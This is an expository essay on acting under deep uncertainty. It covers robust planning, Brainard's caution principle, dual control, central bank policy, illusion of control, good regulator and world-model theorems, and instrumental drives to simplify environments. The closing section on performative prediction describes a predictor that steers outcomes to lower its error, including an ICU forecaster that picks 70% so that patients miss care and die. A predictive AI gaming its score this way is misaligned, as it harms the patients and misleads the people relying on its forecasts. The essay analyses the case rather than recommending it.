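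*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how seven states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. According to Mearns and colleagues, the analysts found the best set of actions for each of many futures and noted which actions kept appearing. Their strategies are robust because they begin with the actions that were best in most futures, and flexible because later actions depend on which future arrives. However, the analysts can test a plan only in futures that their models can represent, so the method is weaker against unknown outcomes. It also doesn't remove the disagreement between cautious rules, since Mearns and colleagues accept that no measure of robustness is best in all circumstances and that different measures can rank the same plans differently.

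Robust decision making borrows from an older method that RAND developed for the United States Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) advise an organization to list the assumptions its plans depend on and find those that could fail. It can then take *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more or less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organization for that failure. It also watches for *signposts*, events that indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. Only shaping is control in the sense used here. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing in the short term could prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, so it is better evidence of how planners think than of what succeeds.

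The Army used the method to plan up to thirty years ahead, assuming among other things that its long-range weapons would stay effective. The main shaping action was to concentrate research on countering whatever might defeat precision guidance and stealth. The signposts were demonstrations of new technology, which usually come well before an army can field it. But an army could still be surprised, as happened with new anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so Dewar and colleagues thought some hedging should begin at once. Training soldiers to fight without long-range weapons would be one hedge, because it prepares them for the weapons' failure but doesn't make that failure less likely.

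Another assumption was that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. The planners imagined the United Nations taking over as the main peacekeeper, and found very little the Army could do to influence this. They also couldn't think of any single event that would clearly signal it. Both assumptions were deeply uncertain, but the Army could shape only one of them. It had a reason to choose control there because it had some influence, and greater uncertainty about peacekeeping would not have given it influence over who kept the peace.

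The oil company Shell made a similar division. It was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic, which would be profitable only if gas prices didn't fall. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that limit and flood the market. Shell monitored the politics and identified possible reformers in advance, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. It also prepared hedges against a collapse in oil prices. Shell couldn't prevent a collapse, but it could influence what customers would pay for its gasoline, so it began research on a cleaner, high-performance fuel that it could sell for more.

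Dewar and colleagues also give a test for when it is safe to wait. Planners should ask whether they will be warned that an assumption is failing early enough to act. If they expect no warning, they should ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the failure. Auckland Council addresses the same concern in its plans for rising seas by agreeing on triggers, such as a certain frequency of floods, at which it will change course before the damage becomes severe. A farmer who needs three months to build a levee can wait for a town's decision that will come a year before the next flood, but if the only warning is a weather forecast two days ahead, the farmer has to build early, plant something hardy or accept the loss.

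## Acting when the effect of one's own actions is uncertain

Suppose the farmer's levee, until now assumed to hold in every flood, may fail. The farmer knows only that the probability of failure in a flood is at most 0.5. If the levee fails, the farmer loses the tender crop as well as the 32 spent on building. In the worst case a flood is certain and the levee fails half the time, so building is worth 0.5 × 100 − 32 = 18 on average. The forecast is worth at least 32 and the hardy crop 40, so a maxmin farmer plants the hardy crop and neither predicts nor controls. This farmer would build the levee only if it were sure to hold in at least 72% of floods.

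The same doubt affects other decision rules differently. A Bayesian farmer who assigns a 50% chance to a flood, and a 25% chance to the levee failing during a flood, values the levee at 55.5 and the forecast at 61. This farmer therefore buys the forecast, but would have built the levee if it were perfect. A farmer who compares averages and minimizes the largest regret still builds the levee, because the largest regrets remain 32 for the levee and 36 for the forecast.

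So under two of the three rules, control loses the advantage it gained from uncertainty about the flood when agents are also uncertain about the levee. Uncertainty about the world strengthens the case for control only if agents know the effects of their own actions rather better than they know the world.

### How much to do when the effect is uncertain

The farmer either builds a levee or doesn't, but many agents also have to decide how strongly to act. Suppose a rice field needs g = 10 more centimeters of water, and the farmer can open an old sluice gate by any number of turns, u. Each turn adds b centimeters. The farmer doesn't know b, but knows its mean m and variance v. The loss is the square of the gap that remains, (g − bu)², so too much water is as bad as too little.

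The economist William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out what governments should do in this position. The expected loss is

E[(g − bu)²] = (g − mu)² + vu².

The first term is the square of the gap that the farmer expects to leave. The second is the uncertainty that the farmer adds by acting, and it grows with the size of the action. The loss is smallest where its derivative, −2m(g − mu) + 2vu, is zero, which gives

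u = gm / (m² + v).

If every turn adds exactly 1 centimeter, the farmer makes ten turns. If the mean is still 1 but the variance is 1, the farmer makes only five. For example, there might be equal chances that every turn adds nothing or that every turn adds 2 centimeters. Ten turns would then leave the field 10 centimeters too dry or 10 centimeters too wet, a loss of 100 either way, which is the same as for leaving the gate shut. Five turns would leave it 10 centimeters too dry or exactly right, for an average loss of 50. The Bank of England's *monetary policy and uncertainty* explains that policymakers accept bias, missing the target on average, to reduce the variance of the outcome.

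Uncertainty that is merely added to the outcome has no such effect. Rain might raise or lower the water by an unknown amount that averages zero and is unrelated to b. This increases the expected loss by the variance of the rain, however far the farmer opens the gate, so the best number of turns doesn't change. A farmer who knows exactly what the gate does should open it just as far as if the rain were certain.

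Uncertainty about an action's effect can also make extra tools more valuable. Suppose each turn adds 0.5 or 1.5 centimeters, so that v is 0.25. The best plan is eight turns, with an average loss of 20. If the farmer has a second gate of the same kind, with errors independent of the first gate's, the best plan is about 4.4 turns of each, and the average loss falls to about 11. A farmer who knew exactly how much each turn of the first gate would add would not need the second. Agents that doubt their own influence may therefore use each tool less but want more of them, though the benefit shrinks if the tools tend to fail together.

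### When the agent knows only a range

Brainard's farmer needs a mean and a variance for b, but under deep uncertainty may know only that b lies between m − d and m + d. In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, the economist Gadi Barlevy derives what a maxmin agent should do in that case.

If the farmer takes the full action g/m, the field ends up too dry by gd/m if the gate is as weak as it could be, and too wet by the same amount if it is as strong as it could be. Fewer turns would worsen the first error and more would worsen the second, so g/m gives the smallest worst-case error as long as that error is less than the original gap, which is true when d is smaller than m. If d is larger than m, b might be negative, meaning that the gate might drain the field. Any turn in either direction could then widen the gap, so the farmer leaves the gate alone.

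The table compares the two kinds of farmer when the gap is 10 and the mean effect is 1. The farmer who follows Brainard's rule assigns equal probability to the two extreme effects, so the variance is d². The maxmin farmer treats those effects and any between them as possible.

| Extreme effects of one turn (cm) | Turns under Brainard's rule | Turns under maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 10 |
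| 0.5 and 1.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 and 1.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| −0.1 and 2.1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| −1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |

Under Brainard's rule, the farmer does steadily less as uncertainty grows but never stops entirely, whereas the maxmin farmer acts at full strength as long as the direction of the effect is certain and does nothing once the direction becomes uncertain.

Barlevy thinks this sudden change makes the maxmin rule less appealing. With effects between 0.1 and 1.9, ten turns could leave a gap of 9 centimeters, so the farmer risks flooding the field to improve the worst case by just 1 centimeter compared with doing nothing. With effects between −0.1 and 2.1, the farmer gives up ten turns that would probably help, again to improve the worst case by 1 centimeter.

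The full-strength result also requires the range to be symmetric around the farmer's best guess. In general, the maxmin farmer divides the gap by the midpoint of the range. If the best guess is 1 but the effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, the midpoint is 1.5 and the farmer makes 6.7 turns, fewer than a farmer certain of the best guess would make. If the range is 0.1 to 1.3, the midpoint is 0.7 and the farmer makes 14.3 turns, which is more than the certain farmer would make.

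Knowing the direction of one's influence is also not enough when acting is expensive. The farmer with the unreliable levee knows it can only help keep water out, but still doesn't build it. Turning the gate costs nothing, while the levee costs 32 and guarantees too little protection to be worth the money.

This may be a better argument for effectual reasoning than the general claim that the future is unpredictable. The chef who asks a friend for a deposit has a fairly good idea of what asking will achieve. If she put the same effort into advertising to strangers, she might win a hundred customers or none. By starting with people she knows and skills she has, she chooses actions whose effects are less uncertain. But the argument doesn't extend to shaping a whole market, where she may not know whether a lower price would attract customers or make them doubt the food.

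### Acting in order to learn

Both rules treat each decision as if it were the last. In the early 1960s the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that someone controlling an uncertain process must both steer it toward the goal and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. He called this *dual control*.

Suppose the rice field has all the water it needs this week but will need 10 more centimeters next week. Every turn of the gate adds the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 centimeters, and any surplus drains away between the weeks. If the farmer leaves the gate shut this week, the best plan for next week is eight turns, with an average loss of 20. If the farmer makes one unnecessary turn now, the field will be 0.5 or 1.5 centimeters too wet, for an average loss of 1.25. But the farmer can then measure the water to learn how much a turn adds, and add exactly 10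 centimeters next week. Because the early turn reduces the total loss, uncertainty about the gate is a reason to do more at first.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens to agents that never look further than the next step. Their "cautious" controller follows Brainard's rule, with an extra term for the cost of acting. The more uncertain it is about its influence, the less it does, and the less it does, the less it learns. If beliefs and noise are normally distributed, and w is the variance of the noise, one action of size u reduces the variance of b from v to

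vw / (u²v + w).

Suppose v is 100 and w is also 100, because rain often moves the water level by 10 centimeters. Under Brainard's rule the farmer opens the gate by about a tenth of a turn, which reduces v only to about 99. The farmer can continue this way for weeks while the field stays dry, even though one full turn would have halved v. Control theorists call this the "turn-off phenomenon". The rain made no difference when the farmer had only one decision to make, but it matters over repeated decisions because it hides the effect of the gate. A maxmin farmer who plans only one step ahead and is unsure whether opening the gate raises or lowers the water does worse, because that farmer leaves the gate shut and learns nothing.

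When Klenske and Hennig gave their controller two steps instead of one, the best first action was nonzero and could be either positive or negative. Even when planning ahead, the controller was more cautious than one that treated its best guess as the truth. The agent can't use what it learns from the last action, so it should choose that action by the cautious rule.

For probing to help, it must also affect what the agent learns. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a theorem by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They proved that an agent can treat its best estimate as certain exactly when its actions don't affect how uncertain its later estimates will be. A farmer who knows how the gate works but not how much rain will fall can do this, because turning the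 gate reveals nothing about next week's weather.

*Adaptive dual control* explains that finding the ideal mixture of caution and probing is usually computationally intractable, and that many approximate methods start with a cautious controller and add some probing. How the agent probes matters too. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compared three controllers in a simulation. One never explored deliberately, one disturbed the system at random, and one chose disturbances to reduce particular uncertainties. The targeted explorer performed best overall. The random explorer did slightly better than it after exploration ended, but not by enough to make up for doing worse during exploration.

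Some of what expert entrepreneurs do looks like probing. The expert who planned to start selling before he had a product would have been using a small amount of control to improve his predictions.

### Caution and force in monetary policy

Central banks have argued over these rules for decades. A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down, but it doesn't know exactly how strongly rates affect inflation or how long a burst of inflation would last if it did nothing.

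Many central bankers have taken Brainard's result as a reason to move slowly. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (John Williams, 2013) derived the best policies for a central bank that is unsure what effects its policies have. In *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty* (May 2026), Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, listed Brainard's principle among those that help central banks through uncertainty. He said his bank would wait and watch during that year's energy shock.

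A rival approach, *robust control*, comes from engineering. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent (2001) studied policymakers who know that their models are only approximations and who choose rules that still work if the economy differs from the model by a limited amount. This usually means following the maxmin rule. In early applications to monetary policy, robust rules were more aggressive than the rules for a bank that was certain of its model. Brainard's advice therefore seemed to hold only for banks that could put probabilities on their uncertainty.

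Barlevy argues that this was a misunderstanding, because the two groups of economists were studying different kinds of uncertainty. Brainard's government is unsure how strongly its actions affect the economy, and a maxmin government in the same position can be even more passive. In the model Barlevy adapts from Sargent's earlier work, the bank knows exactly how its interest rate affects the economy but not how persistent shocks are.

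In that model, a fraction ρ of each shock carries over into the next period, and the bank sets its policy to offset a fraction a of the last shock. If the bank knows that ρ is 0.6, it should set a to 0.6. Suppose instead that ρ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Apart from new shocks that the bank can't foresee, its average loss is proportional to

(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²).

If a is 0.6, it differs from ρ by 0.2 at either extreme, but the loss is 0.111 when ρ is 0.8 and only 0.048 when ρ is 0.4. Persistent shocks build up, so underreacting to them is worse than overreacting to shocks that would soon have faded. The bank minimizes its worst-case loss by setting a to about 0.64.

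The stronger response doesn't depend on maxmin. A Bayesian bank that gave ρ equal chances of being 0.4 or 0.8 would respond even more strongly, setting a to 0.68. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Ulf Söderström (2002) similarly found that a bank unsure about the persistence of inflation may do best to respond more aggressively, while uncertainty about the other parameters of his model dampens the response. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), this result dates to Roger Craine's work in 1979, long before the debate over robust control. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) concludes that aggressiveness is a feature of particular models and not of robustness itself.

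"Aggressive" can also be ambiguous when a bank has two goals. Suppose it cares equally about inflation and output, and has to reduce output to bring inflation down. If reducing output by one unit lowers inflation by one unit, the bank should let half of an inflationary shock through. If the same reduction might lower inflation by only half a unit, a maxmin bank assumes that it will and lets 80% through, which protects output more aggressively but does less about inflation.

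Isabel Schnabel (2022) applied these distinctions in a speech, *Monetary Policy and the Great Volatility*. She urged central banks to respond forcefully to the inflation that followed the pandemic, and called this the "robust control" approach. She accepted Brainard's principle for banks that are unsure how their policies work, but said it fails when they are unsure how persistent inflation is. She said it also fails when interest rates are close to their lower limit, because a bank that waits may be unable to cut them further.

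The Federal Reserve adjusted interest rates in steps and paused its cuts in the summer of 2008, but after conditions worsened in September it quickly cut rates almost to zero. The second reason Philip Jefferson (2024) gives for this in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* is that policymakers knew they might soon be unable to do more. An agent that expects to lose influence therefore has a reason to use it early, even if unsure of the effect.

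Caution can also change how other people behave. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's principle as generally wise but argue that it gives central banks a "cautiousness bias". As BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) explains the argument, businesses and workers expect more inflation when they see a hesitant bank, and the bank may then have to act more strongly from a worse position. Brainard's formula may therefore recommend too little action to agents whose partners and rivals are watching them, a problem the rice farmer doesn't have because the field doesn't respond to the farmer's reputation.

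### People who pay for control or overestimate it

A person may want control for reasons other than getting better results. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked them to estimate each person's chance of success. Based on those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

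Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the comparison uses people's own beliefs, however inflated. It did contribute to the difference found in an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, which compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs and wanted only to maximize their earnings. A desire for control was the only possible explanation for 34% of that difference.

These participants could put a probability on both bets, so deep uncertainty doesn't explain their choices. Their choices weren't necessarily irrational either, since someone may enjoy relying on themselves enough to pay for it. Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that most people value making their own choices even when it brings no other benefit, though a substantial minority would rather not choose. If founders are mostly people who like control, they might prefer it to forecasting even in predictable markets.

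People can also believe they have influence when they have none. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this the *illusion of control* in 1975. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe one of her studies, in which some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The first group was also more confident of winning.

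Later tests have given little support to Langer's better-known claim, that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. People may have some other reason to hold on to a ticket they chose, such as liking it.

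Other forms of the illusion have replicated better. Langer and Jane Roth found that early wins in a game of pure chance made people think they were good at predicting it. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, which records attempts to repeat the study, lists one successful replication with a smaller effect than expected and one mixed result. A founder whose first venture succeeded by luck could make the same mistake.

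A false sense of control can also affect how long people persist. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, researchers made a light bulb light up more often to lead participants to believe they were influencing it. Those who felt more in control kept going longer as their rewards shrank. Such persistence could help someone through a bad month, but it could also keep a founder in a business that will never recover.

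Even people who pay close attention to the evidence can develop an illusion of control. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people often reported control over events they hadn't influenced, but mostly when their actions and the events had happened to coincide. In simulations, sensitivity to such coincidences produced the illusion without any further bias.

The way people act can make these coincidences harder to detect. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, participants decided whether to give a medicine to a series of fictitious patients, who often recovered whether or not they got it. Gamblers rated the medicine's responsibility for the recoveries at 70.6 on average and the comparison group rated it at 57.2, when the correct answer was zero. Participants who gave the medicine more often tended to think it was more effective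 (a correlation of 0.42). Someone who treats nearly every patient sees many recoveries after treatment but has few untreated patients to compare them with. Participants could only find out that the medicine did nothing by withholding it from some of the patients they were trying to cure.

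## How control and prediction depend on each other

The gamblers who credited a useless medicine with recoveries had misjudged the effects of their own actions. If every agent needs a roughly correct model of its environment to control it, then control can't replace forecasting, because the agent still has to forecast what its actions will do. Several theorems seem to prove that controllers need such models, though some prove less than their popular summaries claim. Prediction may also depend on control, because an agent that can't predict its surroundings can sometimes change them until it can.

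### The good regulator theorem

A *regulator* is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady while its surroundings change. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anyone who designs a regulator must model the system, and that a successful brain must do the same.

Suppose the river beside the farmer's rice field can be low, normal or high, and the farmer responds by setting a sluice gate. The river and the gate together determine how much water the field gets. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

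H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the field always gets the same amount and grows as the amounts vary. Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same state of the system with the same action.

To see why, suppose that when the river is high the farmer sometimes opens the gate one turn and sometimes three. If these settings leave different amounts of water in the field, the farmer could make the outcomes less varied by always producing whichever amount is already more common, so switching between settings wasn't the best policy. If they leave the same amount, switching between settings is needlessly complicated. Either way, the simplest of the best policies has one gate setting for each state of the river.

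This is all that "model" means in the theorem. A card that lists a gate setting for each of three river levels would count, even if the person following it had no idea why it worked. So would a card with a single setting, if that setting happened to be best at every level. Low entropy isn't the same as success in the ordinary sense, since a field that is always flooded to a depth of one meter has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

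John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any math paper he has seen. He points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it. He then describes conditions under which the best regulator would need a model.

Suppose the farmer reads river reports all winter but can keep only brief notes. In spring, the farmer learns what needs deciding, such as what to plant, whether to buy insurance or how to set the gate. A farmer who knew in advance that only the gate mattered could write down the best setting and forget the rest. But suppose any two different beliefs about the river would call for different choices in at least one possible decision. Then the shortest notes that always allow the best choice contain exactly the farmer's probabilities for the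 state of the river, given the winter's reports.

Wentworth's farmer needs a model because the farmer doesn't yet know which problem will come up. This is a difficulty for effectuation theory, in which unclear goals are one reason not to rely on prediction. People who don't know what they will want may have more reason to learn about the world in general, but only if they can tell which facts might matter, and Sarasvathy would reply that they often can't.

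### Regulating without a forecast

A thermostat is the usual example of control without prediction. It might turn the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 25. It doesn't forecast the weather, and it works just as well on an unexpectedly cold day.

Conant and Ashby call regulation *error-controlled* when the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong, as a thermostat does. They consider it inferior to *cause-controlled* regulation, in which the regulator senses the disturbance itself and can act before an error occurs. A cow uses both. If its blood cools, a center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first.

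The thermostat also depends on its installer's knowledge that the heater warms the room. If it were wired to an air conditioner instead, it would make a cold room colder. Feedback can therefore replace knowledge of what will disturb the system, but not knowledge of which way one's actions push it. Feedback also works only when errors are small enough to correct. The farmer can adjust a gate after seeing the water level, but a levee built after a flood can't prevent the damage that flood has done.

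Engineers have a more exact result for feedback controllers, called the *internal model principle*. Its central claim is that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of outside disturbances contains a model of whatever causes them, as summarized in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the rice field leaks 6 centimeters of water a day, and the farmer doesn't know this. A simple controller lets in 2 centimeters a day for every centimeter the field is short. It settles at a shortfall of 3 centimeters, where the inflow equals the leak. A better controller keeps increasing the flow while the field is short and reduces it while the field is too full. It can settle only when there is no shortfall or excess, and its flow then matches the leak. This controller has an internal model in the sense that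 it can produce a constant flow to cancel a constant leak. If the leak rose and fell over the day, the controller would need a component that rises and falls with the same period.

*The internal model principle*, an explanatory post, warns that every word of the principle's usual one-sentence version needs qualifying. Wonham (2018), who helped prove the principle in the 1970s, asks whether "good" regulation requires an internal model and defines "good" as perfect tracking. A farmer who can live with being 3 centimeters short doesn't need one. The model can also contain much less than a forecast. The farmer has to know that the leak is steady, but not how large it is. So feedback works well against some unknown quantities, but protects less when the agent can't list the kinds of disturbance that might occur. The principle comes from linear systems, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* describes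 several further conditions that engineers rely on to build such controllers for nonlinear systems.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the old claim that every good regulator must have a model of the system it regulates, but they redefine what it means to have a model. They prove that whenever an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This applies even to a doorstop, which an observer can interpret as believing that the door is where it should be and will stay there, and as never changing that belief. Virgo and colleagues accept that this interpretation is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Because the theorem holds for all good regulators, it can't be used to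 identify which ones have to predict anything.

### What an agent that can pursue many goals must know

The case that control needs prediction is stronger when an agent must be able to pursue many different goals. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that stay in one environment but receive new goals.

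*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, because researchers apply it to everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent doesn't act at random and is competent enough that, for every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assume nothing about the agent's inner workings.

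The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a pump starts 70% of the time, and an observer wants to infer this rate from the agent's choices. Before trying the pump ten times, the agent must press one of two buttons. It succeeds with the left button if the pump starts at most r times, and with the right button if the pump starts more than r times.

| r | Chance of success after pressing left | Chance of success after pressing right |
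|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best agent presses the right button when r is 6 or less and the left button when r is 7 or more. An observer who sees only where the agent switches can infer that the pump starts between about 65% and 74% of the time, and can narrow this range by setting bets with more attempts. An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, but if it chose the left button when the right one was far better, it would fail too often to count as competent.

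Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals with 1,001 stages, the error is at most 0.024 when δ is 0.1. When δ is 0.9, meaning the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, the error is still at most 0.071. The behavior of an agent that does even moderately well at very long tasks must therefore reflect how the environment works.

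The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the possible error is about 0.0015, which is larger than P, so the agent may not know whether the event happens once in a thousand tries or never. A generally competent agent can therefore lack a useful estimate of the chance that a dam will fail.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

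The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. The farmer can choose the gate that is more likely to fill the field today without knowing whether it works 90% of the time or 20%. The thermostat has one goal and never looks ahead, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

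The theorem shows that an agent's behavior contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Still, it seems to imply that if nobody can learn how an environment works, no agent can be reliably good at reaching distant goals in it, and that seeking control won't help, since reliable control over many distant outcomes would require the missing knowledge.

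However, the theorem applies only to agents that can pursue any goal they are given. Effectual entrepreneurs don't need that ability, because they let their goals change to suit what they can do.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. These agents still have to learn about their environment, although an observer can't recover as good a model from them as from agents that don't randomize. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for agents competent at far fewer goals than it originally required.

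*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks. If the agent can't see the whole state, it must also remember enough to tell apart any two histories that call for clearly different bets. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its tasks never test. An agent that has done well so far may therefore know little about what its past tasks left out, which is where an unforeseen outcome would come from.

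Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an agent with a single goal has to know. They assume that an observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment and then learns which policy is best for the goal. If there are n states and m possible actions in each, learning this policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The best policy for a thermostat that turns the heating on or off in a cold or a warm room would provide 2 bits, because there are two actions to choose between in each of two states. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the simulation, the best policy would provide about 46 bits. This is far less than a full description of the environment, which takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

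Even agents with many tasks may need to model only part of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out a range of instructions must have *partial* world models, which cover the actions relevant to those instructions. In tabletop robotics tasks, agents that planned with partial models considered fewer options and earned higher rewards than agents that planned with full models.

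An agent can acquire prediction and control in either order. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), brains evolved to control behavior, and prediction developed as a by-product. Agents built on language models first learn to predict text, and engineers later connect them to tools that let them act. Such an agent may describe a plan fluently but have a poor idea of whether it can carry the plan out, because it learned from records of what people did and not from the results of its own actions. Control requires an agent to predict how the world will respond to its actions, which is different from predicting a world it only observes.

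### Making the environment simpler

So far, prediction has been something that control requires, but control can also make prediction cheaper. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Simplifying the environment*, proposed that almost any intelligent agent has reason to make its environment simpler and more predictable, in a way that suits its goals. If this is right, simplification is another case of instrumental convergence. (The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since derived a related bias toward leaving less to chance.)

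Sotala argues that an environment with more interacting parts takes more computation to predict. Ten switches that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations. An agent that fixes three of them in place has only 128 left to consider. People do something similar when they build houses with a stable indoor climate, and programmers do it when they hide the details of a system so that they can think about a few parts at a time.

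Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass described a version of this idea in 1995, in work on how AI systems might "stabilize" their environments. They started from everyday habits, such as putting glasses back in the same cupboard, eating dinner at the same time and leaving a paper on the desk to see it in the morning. People also keep supplies in stock, ideally so reliably that they never have to ask whether something will be there. A chef who reorders rice whenever the bin is half empty doesn't need to forecast each week whether she will run out.

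At least one example on their list is a robust plan rather than control. One of them always flew to conferences as late as possible and planned to fly home as late as possible on the last day, so that he could book without knowing the schedule. Like the chef's full bin, this saves him from forecasting, but in a different way.

A commenter on Sotala's post objected that the idea may not be new. On this view, people who buy insurance or resist change could just be averse to risk, and people who form habits are saving effort as part of a general drive for efficiency. Sotala agreed that these were good points, and the motive does seem to come from risk aversion and the need to save effort. An agent that was indifferent to risk and could compute anything instantly and without effort would have no reason to give up something valuable for a simpler world.

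Simplification can still be a convergent goal, because every real agent has limited time and computing power, whatever its final goal. But the strength of the motive depends on how much time and computing power prediction takes. A more capable agent might simplify less, because it can cope with more complexity. Deep uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to simplify only if it knows which changes would make things simpler. Sotala notes that an agent that destroyed parts of the world to simplify it could make it harder to understand, by replacing conditions that people have studied for centuries with ones that nobody has studied.

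Sotala also grants an exception for agents with rivals. A losing Go player will sometimes complicate the game deliberately, hoping to get lucky and to make the game harder for the opponent to read. An agent that handles complexity better than its competitors has a reason to preserve it or add more. The commenter gave further examples, including encryption and the ink that squids squirt at predators. These agents want a world that they can predict and their rivals can't, which may be simpler or more complicated than the present one.

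### Predictors that change what they predict

A system whose only job is to predict can also benefit from control. Suppose a program forecasts the chance p that a customer will order curry, and we score it by squared error. If the true chance is q, its expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The program can shrink the first term by learning. If 60% of customers order curry and it predicts 80%, its expected error is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. Once it learns the true figure, the error falls to 0.24. It can reduce the second term by learning more about each customer, or by *steering*, which means changing what customers do. Suppose the program also lays out the menu, and prints curry in such large letters that 95% of customers order it. A forecast of 95% then has an expected error of 0.0475, even though the program hasn't learned anything about what people like.

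In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that affect what they forecast. Early work concentrated on whether a predictor's forecasts would stabilize if it were repeatedly retrained on their results. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a case in which they wouldn't. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor forecasts 90%, these patients get extra care and only 20% die. If retraining then lowers the forecast to 20%, they don't get the care and 90% die.

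A program that takes its own influence into account minimizes its expected squared error by forecasting a risk of death of exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care. Without that care, the patients die 90% of the time, and the expected error is 0.13. A forecast slightly above 70% would get them the care but raise the error to about 0.41.

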